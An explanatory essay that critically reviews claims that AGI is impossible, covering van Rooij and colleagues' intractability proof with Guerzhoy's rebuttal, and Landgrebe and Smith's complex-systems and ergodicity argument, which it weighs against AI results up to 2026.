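Their proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and has to say whether a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. This is hard because a short program can scramble its input so thoroughly, as encryption does, that the labels look random to anyone who doesn't know the program.

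If Ingenia had a fast learning method, somebody could use it to solve Hirahara's problem:

1. Give the method the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were behaviours.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it doesn't.

When a perfect program exists, the method will, by assumption, find one that beats chance. When none exists, the tests will show that the method has failed. The four steps would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, which is a contradiction, so Ingenia cannot have such a method.

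Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human in lax tests but fails rigorous ones. They also rule out making a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make and combine the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole. The trade publication Computable reported the result as meaning there will never be enough computing power to create AGI by machine learning.

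### The assumption about human behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof uses the symbol D for two different things. In the story about Dr Ingenia, D is the distribution of situations and behaviours found among people. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently, including the ones in Hirahara's problem. The proof therefore assumes that Ingenia's method must work on all of them. Without that assumption, the first of the four steps fails, because a method that learns from people might be useless on scrambled strings.

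The remaining proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce. Computer scientists already knew that some simple functions are infeasible to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition".

Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "AGI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that this task is intractable too, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also make it intractable to learn to tell bright images from dark ones, which is trivial. Calling human behaviour unlearnable on these grounds is like saying that a guest list is hard to draw up when each condition names two people because it is hard when each condition names three. The forum post *10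 quick takes about AGI* makes the same general point, that particular cases of a hard problem can have a regularity somebody can exploit.

Human behaviour has many regularities, such as chess players making legal moves and people writing mostly grammatical sentences. A learning method can have an inductive bias, which is a built-in tendency to look for certain patterns. The network that learned ImageNet looked for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs because objects can appear anywhere in them.

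Every learning method needs a bias toward some patterns over others. Suppose a learner has seen the correct labels, each 0 or 1, for seven of the eight strings of three bits and has to predict the eighth. If every way of labelling the strings is equally likely, the last label is 0 half the time, so no method can beat a coin toss. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from results of this kind that no general learning exists independent of a particular distribution of tasks. That is correct, but it is a weak objection to the routes to AGI, because most definitions of AGI ask only for the tasks that people can do. Even Legg and Hutter's very broad definition gives more weight to simpler environments.

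Van Rooij and colleagues stress that their distributions are not completely arbitrary, since a computer has to be able to sample from them efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this requirement excludes far too little, because it still allows text that no person would write and data labelled by a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to be infeasible to reverse. In a later article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest repeat the intractability claim and add that the Sun will die out before anyone creates AGI this way. They do not address Guerzhoy's objection.

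Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that some human behaviour really is unlearnable because people can carry out very complicated algorithms, including encryption, with pen and paper. If the data include people's working, a learner can pick up the steps. If the data leave out a secret key, prediction is impossible, but this failure is not interesting, because another person couldn't predict the result either and an AI system that had the key could run the encryption program.

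Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against the proof as it stands, but he does not claim to have shown that human-level intelligence is learnable. Proving that it is not learnable would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and a demonstration that no inductive bias suits it, and nobody has either. Van Rooij and colleagues are still right on a narrower point, that people who call AGI inevitable can't rely on the idea that the mind is a kind of computation, because a computation can exist and still be infeasible to find.

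### Checking the prediction against real systems

The theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations get longer, so success at a fixed length cannot refute it. But van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing AI systems fail to meet even their low standard, including for single capacities such as language, and this is wrong for written text. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had a loss of about 1.94, which means that it typically gave a probability of about 14% to the token a person had written next. A random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01% of the time.

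Van Rooij and colleagues have better support for their claim that AI systems behave differently from people, which tests by Kelly and colleagues showed. But a system can match people's performance without making the same mistakes, and an employer would usually prefer one that didn't make them. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" as one target, but their success criterion measures only whether a system is human-like.

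Even a sound version of the theorem would leave some routes open, because Dr Ingenia can use any method but has only examples of behaviour to work from. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also gets information from a checker, which can reward a proof that no person has written. Brain emulation gets information from scans and recordings of neurons.

### Minds as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (first published in 2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible for a different reason. Their two stated premises are that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them run on a computer. Their conclusion also needs a third premise, which Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* lists first: engineers can build AGI only by emulating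 the kind of system that produces human intelligence.

"Complex" is a technical term here. In a review of the book, Simon (2023) lists seven features of a fully complex system. For example, a supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium, small differences in its starting state lead to large ones later, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps changing.

The formal part of the case concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate the opposite with a gamble devised by Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has multiplied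 their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Starting with £100, after 100 rounds:

average over all possible players: £100 × 1.05^100 ≈ £13,150

a player with 50 wins and 50 losses: £100 × 0.9^50 ≈ £0.52

A few very lucky players hold nearly all the money, so the average tells an ordinary player almost nothing about their own future.

A machine learning model that makes few errors in training and testing is guaranteed to keep making few only if new data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing and the guarantee never applies.

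Peters's gamble is non-ergodic but easy to model. A few lines of code can simulate it, and anyone who watched it for a while could learn both multipliers. Landgrebe and Smith accept that it is much more regular than a real complex system. Their argument therefore depends on how much regularity real life contains, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't determine.

The lack of a guarantee also does not prove that learning cannot reach human-level intelligence. People learn from the past without a guarantee that it will help them in the same changing world. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says the human brain discovers the rules of activity in open environments "every day". Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they agree that a physical system can do this.

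### Modelling a mind or matching its performance

Some opponents of Landgrebe and Smith argue that if the brain is a physical system, a powerful enough computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody can obtain the necessary equations and starting state, because the brain consists of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They say they never claimed that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody knew both.

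This is a good argument against an exact copy of a brain, but a much weaker one against the emulation Sandberg and Bostrom proposed, in which the copy's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. As Simon points out, most complex systems, and even three bodies moving under gravity, cannot be solved exactly, so scientists rely on approximations. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no approximation of a brain could be good enough. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, thinks they have shown only that perfect emulation is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques. The long struggle to emulate a worm supports that more modest claim.

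Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one of that brain's possible histories and couldn't predict an open environment. But people have the same limits. Even skilled adults are often surprised, and AGI only has to cope with the world about as well as they do.

The third premise is the weakest. Deep Blue played world-class chess without a model of a brain. Smith accepts that machine learning can beat people in confined settings with fixed rules, so the dispute is over whether open settings are different. Gradient descent doesn't require anyone to write equations for a mind, or even for the task, and the resulting network may work quite unlike a brain.

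Some defenders of neural networks cite the universal approximation theorem, under which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show that training would find the right network, and that it applies only to a function that stays fixed. Both points are correct, and they show that the theorem can't establish that AGI is achievable, but not that AGI is impossible.

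Landgrebe and Smith's complex-systems argument implies that machines can never match people at the two capacities they single out, dialogue and spontaneous adaptation to new situations. But by late 2026, agents could finish software tasks that take a person a working week, and GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's adapter, could work out nearly all the games in ARC-AGI-3. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that programs and games are confined settings.

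Research mathematics is harder to put in that category, because the rules that determine whether a proof is valid don't determine which ideas to try. OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together* describes how its model reached some of its proofs, including obstacles it met and changes of perspective that got around them. An AI model wrote these accounts from the original chains of thought, so they may be tidier than the reasoning was, but the proofs are correct.

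Landgrebe and Smith distrust evidence from benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped reporting in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct programs. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the published solutions from memory.

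Bad tests can make a model look worse than it is, while memorised answers make it look better. Neither can explain success on problems whose answers nobody had published, such as the calculations that Chandra and colleagues gave to Astra and the open problems in mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith also concede in a footnote that language models are "very effective and efficient" in software engineering if people carefully review the output. Their complaint about software is therefore that the models are unreliable, not that they can't do the work.

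The failures of AI models in 2026 fit the claim that learning cannot reach human-level intelligence better than their successes do. Agents did badly at open-ended research, and several models still misjudged simple pictures that most people find easy. The claim requires at least some failures of this kind to be permanent, but the argument gives no way to tell which. Pictures of everyday scenes are about as open-ended as a model's input can be, yet models are quickly getting better at answering questions about them.
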